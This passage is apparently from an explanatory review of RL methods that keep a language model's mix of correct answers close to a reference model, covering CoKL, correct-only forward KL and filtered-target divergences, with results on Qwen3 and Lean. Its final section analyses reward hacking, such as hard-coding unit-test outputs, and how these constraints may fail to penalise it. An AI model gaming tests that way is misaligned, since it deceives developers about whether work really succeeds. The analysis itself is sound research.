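| Keeps both mixes | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 0.83 | 0 |
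| Almost drops B | 79% | 1% | 15% | 5% | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Almost drops D | 60% | 20% | 19% | 1% | 1.01 | 0 |

In all three rows, 0.83 nats of the full forward KL come from the higher success rate. The full divergence is also larger for the policy that almost drops the wrong answer D than for the one that almost drops the right answer B, because the reference model is usually wrong and so its wrong answers carry more weight. CoKL penalises only the loss of B.

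The paper's first theorem gives the best policy when the reward and the constraint apply to the same prompts. The objective is

$$z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^+ \,\|\, \pi_\theta^+)$$

Since *z* cannot exceed 1 and the divergence cannot be negative, the objective is at most 1. It reaches 1 only if the policy is always right and divides its answers between A and B as the reference model does. In the example, the best policy therefore answers A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time for any positive β. With a KL penalty on the full distribution, the best policy always gives some wrong answers.

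The theorem assumes that training can adjust the three parts independently, which may not be possible in a network with shared parameters. It also assumes that the reference model's mix of correct answers is the one to keep. If a rare correct method generalised better than a common one, CoKL would discourage switching to it completely, though forward KL only slightly penalises making the rare method common alongside the old one.

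### The two-term loss

Up to a constant, the CoKL divergence equals

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}^+}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \log z$$

The first term makes the reference model's right answers more likely, which by itself would also raise the policy's total chance of being right. The second term cancels that effect by lowering the probability of the right answers that the policy currently gives. If the policy and the reference model already give right answers in the same proportions, the terms cancel exactly and the constraint has no effect on the policy.

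Before training, the reference model answers each prompt eight times. CoKL stores the correct answers and drops prompts that have none, so it does not protect skills that the reference model shows too rarely. During training, the policy also answers each of these prompts eight times, and its correct answers are the sample for the second term.

If all eight of the policy's answers are wrong, the second term is missing and the update only promotes the stored right answers. On average, this adds a push towards a higher success rate *z*, with (1 − *z*)<sup>8</sup> times the strength of the full gradient of log *z*. That factor is 17% at *z* = 20% and 92% at *z* = 1%. In the experiments, the smallest model had no right answer in 16% of groups, and the largest in 3%. The working version of CoKL therefore still affects the success rate, by helping the policy recover when it has almost stopped solving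 a problem.

### Mathematics followed by chat

A small simulation tested the idea under ideal conditions, with exact rewards and exact penalties. Each input had 200 possible actions, of which 12 were right, and the starting policy chose a right one about 10% of the time. At a matched success rate of about 96%, the policy trained with CoKL produced more of the 12 right actions in 64 samples than the policies trained with an entropy bonus or with a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty. It also stayed closer to the original mix of right actions, but this is expected because CoKL minimises the distance from that mix.

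The main experiment trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics and then on general chat, to measure how much mathematics they forgot. A reward model scored the chat responses. During the chat stage, the constraint applied only to a sample from 512 stored mathematics prompts. One baseline, correct-only forward KL, trains on the reference model's stored correct answers without CoKL's second term.

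Mathematics accuracy and chat reward have different scales, so the researchers normalised them. For each mathematics benchmark, the score before chat training counts as 100 and the score after unconstrained chat training counts as 0. For chat reward, the 0 and 100 are swapped. The overall score is the average of the mathematics and chat scores, so the policies before and after unconstrained chat training both get 50. The table gives the raw results and the normalised overall score.

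| Model and method | Mathematics accuracy | Chat reward | Normalised overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, before chat training | 45.9 | −12.9 | 50.0 |
| 0.6B, no constraint | 4.1 | 74.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.6B, full forward KL | 35.8 | 67.6 | 81.8 |
| 0.6B, correct-only forward KL | 36.8 | 69.3 | 84.1 |
| 0.6B, CoKL | 36.4 | 74.4 | 86.5 |
| 1.7B, before chat training | 58.6 | −8.9 | 50.0 |
| 1.7B, no constraint | 35.0 | 37.5 | 50.0 |
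| 1.7B, full forward KL | 52.1 | 36.6 | 85.5 |
| 1.7B, correct-only forward KL | 52.2 | 36.7 | 85.9 |
| 1.7B, CoKL | 52.5 | 38.1 | 88.3 |
| 4B, before chat training | 69.8 | −5.1 | 50.0 |
| 4B, no constraint | 56.0 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| 4B, full forward KL | 62.3 | 50.0 | 73.5 |
| 4B, correct-only forward KL | 62.2 | 51.1 | 73.4 |
| 4B, CoKL | 62.2 | 51.3 | 74.9 |

All three versions of forward KL prevented most of the forgetting in the two smaller models and nearly half of it in the largest. CoKL had the best overall score at every size, but its lead over correct-only forward KL was small. In the unnormalised average of mathematics and chat, the lead was 2.35 points for the smallest model, 0.88 for the middle one and 0.12 for the largest.

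The researchers object that the unnormalised average mixes incompatible scales, and they add that the largest model forgot less, which left less to gain. Both points are fair, but normalisation can magnify small differences. Unconstrained chat training lowered the 4B model's score on MATH500 by only 5.5 points, so each point became 18 normalised points. CoKL scored 0.6 points higher there than correct-only forward KL, a difference of about three of the 500 problems. That difference alone adds 1.8 points to CoKL's normalised overall score, more than its overall lead of 1.5 points.

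In the raw results, CoKL retained mathematics about as well as correct-only forward KL, slightly worse at one model size and slightly better at the other two. Its advantage was in chat, where it led by 5.1 points for the smallest model and 1.4 for the middle one. This fits the purpose of the second term, which is to remove pressure on the policy that is unrelated to preserving the mix.

These figures are an uncertain measure of chat quality because the same type of score served as both the training reward and the test, so a model could raise its score by exploiting the reward model without giving better responses. In a blind check of 240 responses, another language model agreed with the reward model on 74.8% of the pairs where it preferred one response. This agreement makes the large gains over the starting point credible, but it is too weak to support a difference of 0.2.

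Reverse KL did badly, particularly with the 4B model, whose mathematics accuracy fell to 23.6%, compared with 56.0% without a constraint. The researchers had chosen its coefficient using only the 1.7B model. Since a penalty for drift should not increase forgetting this much, the result probably reflects an unstable run more than a general weakness of reverse KL.

### Why accuracy survives at all

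In theory, CoKL does not constrain the probability of a correct answer, which is what mathematics accuracy measures. A policy that solved a problem only 1% of the time would have a CoKL divergence of zero if its correct answers kept the same relative probabilities as before. The first theorem does not rule this out, because the chat stage gave no reward for mathematics. The observed retention must therefore come from how training works in practice. Training on stored solutions uses the parameters that the policy relies on for mathematics, and omitting the second term pushes up the success rate on problems the policy has begun to fail.

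The ablations are consistent with this. Without the stored right answers, the 1.7B model kept almost none of the mathematical ability that unconstrained training would have lost. Removing the second term instead gives correct-only forward KL, which retained nearly as much as CoKL.

The researchers also tried adding a term to raise the success rate whenever it fell below the reference model's. Retention did not improve consistently, and chat scores fell at every model size. They take this to suggest that forgetting comes more from changes in the mix of right answers than from a lower success rate. But they measured retention as accuracy, so the success rate had fallen. Alternatively, the stored answers may already have provided most of the benefit that the added term could.

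CoKL took about 58% longer than unconstrained GRPO on the first training step with the smallest model, mainly because the policy had to write long mathematics solutions as well as chat responses. Correct-only forward KL took nearly as long as CoKL.

### Filtering the reference model

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, had already proposed keeping the reference model's mix of right answers. They start from the policy they want and train towards it directly. For a verifier *v* that gives 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones, the target is

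$$p(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, v(y, x)$$

This removes the wrong answers and rescales the probabilities of the rest. In the example with A, B, C and D, the target is 75% A and 25% B, which is the best policy under CoKL. Of all the policies that are always correct, it is the closest to the reference model in reverse KL. Shenfeld and colleagues identified this policy as the endpoint of idealised RL without a penalty.

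Kruszewski and colleagues show that an ordinary KL penalty approaches the same target as β goes to zero. They attribute the loss of variety in practice to the divergence that training minimises while approaching that target. As β shrinks, the reward dominates the gradient, which then does very little to keep the policy from settling on a few of the right answers.

Their remedy is to choose a different divergence between the policy and the target, from a family that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. Each response receives the score

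$$\min\!\left(\left(\frac{p(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,\; 10\right)$$

A wrong answer always scores −1. If a right answer is 16 times as common under the target as under the policy, it scores 7 at α = 0.25 but only 0.003 at α = 0.999. A low α strongly rewards right answers that are much rarer under the policy than under the target, while a high α gives all right answers almost the same score, as an ordinary right-or-wrong reward does. The cap of 10 is necessary because training with a low α is otherwise unstable.

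They tested the method on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. Variety matters in this task because a hard theorem counts as proved if any one of many attempts succeeds. They trained a 7-billion-parameter prover on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others.

GRPO without a KL penalty did much better than the starting model on a single attempt, but the starting model did better with 16 attempts. For one theorem, GRPO produced the same proof 16 times. The new method at α = 0.25 solved more theorems in 256 attempts than any other method tested, and also beat the starting model on a single attempt. At α = 0.999, it matched the RL methods on a single attempt and usually kept more variety.

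The trade-off remained, since no version was best at every number of attempts. α controlled it, as β does in a KL penalty. GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty (β = 0.1) also improved results on a single attempt without losing much over 256. With either that penalty or α = 0.25, only three theorems that the starting model could prove became unsolvable. Kruszewski and colleagues note that their evidence comes mainly from one model and one task. They also leave open whether the choice of divergence changes the optimum a network can reach or only the path to it.

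Correct-only forward KL, the baseline that CoKL narrowly beat, is the α = 0 version of this idea applied to old prompts. It trains the policy both to answer correctly and to preserve the mix of correct answers, while CoKL constrains only the mix and leaves the success rate to the reward. When the same verifier supplies the reward, both methods have the same optimum.

### When the score is wrong

All three methods use a reward function or verifier to determine which outputs are good. Suppose a program passes its unit tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. The refiner is instructed to copy it, because its reward is already 1, and the filter then discards the copy. The exploit is therefore unconstrained, however far it is from anything the reference model would normally write. The refiner could also introduce the exploit. If the reference model repairs a failing program by hard-coding the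 outputs, the new version scores higher and the policy trains towards it.

CoKL and filtering offer some protection if the reference model can also produce an honest solution. Suppose the reference model writes a working program 19.9% of the time and a hard-coded one 0.1% of the time. The target for both methods is then 99.5% working programs and 0.5% hard-coded ones. A policy that hard-coded 90% of its accepted answers would have a CoKL divergence of 2.3 nats, even though the verifier could not distinguish the two kinds of program.

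On a harder problem, the reference model might write a hard-coded program 0.1% of the time and never write a working one. Both methods then target a policy that hard-codes every time, and CoKL applies no penalty for reaching it. This case is more worrying because developers often use RL on problems that the reference model cannot yet solve.

A plain KL penalty is the same for a given change in the policy, regardless of the score. On the harder problem, a policy that always hard-codes has a reverse KL of 6.9 nats. The best policy would hard-code 0.3% of the time at β = 1 but 96% of the time at β = 0.1. As with the earlier shortcut, a coefficient large enough to stop this exploit would suppress an equally rare honest solution just as much.

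Verifiers also reject some good answers. If a checker accepts only one way of writing a fraction, the filtered target assigns zero probability to every other way, and CoKL lets the policy stop producing them. Neither CoKL nor filtering preserves anything useful in answers that are wrong only at the end, such as sound partial reasoning or an honest admission of uncertainty. This could matter for factual reliability, since Li, Cao and colleagues found that training on incorrect responses damaged it more than training on correct ones.

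A reference model cannot reliably judge the quality of an output on its own. In one of the refiner's chat examples, the policy says that a honey mushroom can live in outer space and was found in space debris. The refiner repeats this word for word. Ma and colleagues present the answer as accurate, although the claim appears to be false.

How serious these problems are depends on the check. Lean verifies each step of a proof, so an accepted proof is very unlikely to be wrong. Unit tests cover only some inputs, and a reward model can be wrong in ways nobody anticipated. The constraint can also use a different check from the reward. A developer could reward a program for passing one set of tests but treat it as correct for the constraint only if it also passes a second, hidden set. A program that hard-coded the first set would then no longer qualify for copying or preservation, though an error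 common to both sets could still let an incorrect program qualify.
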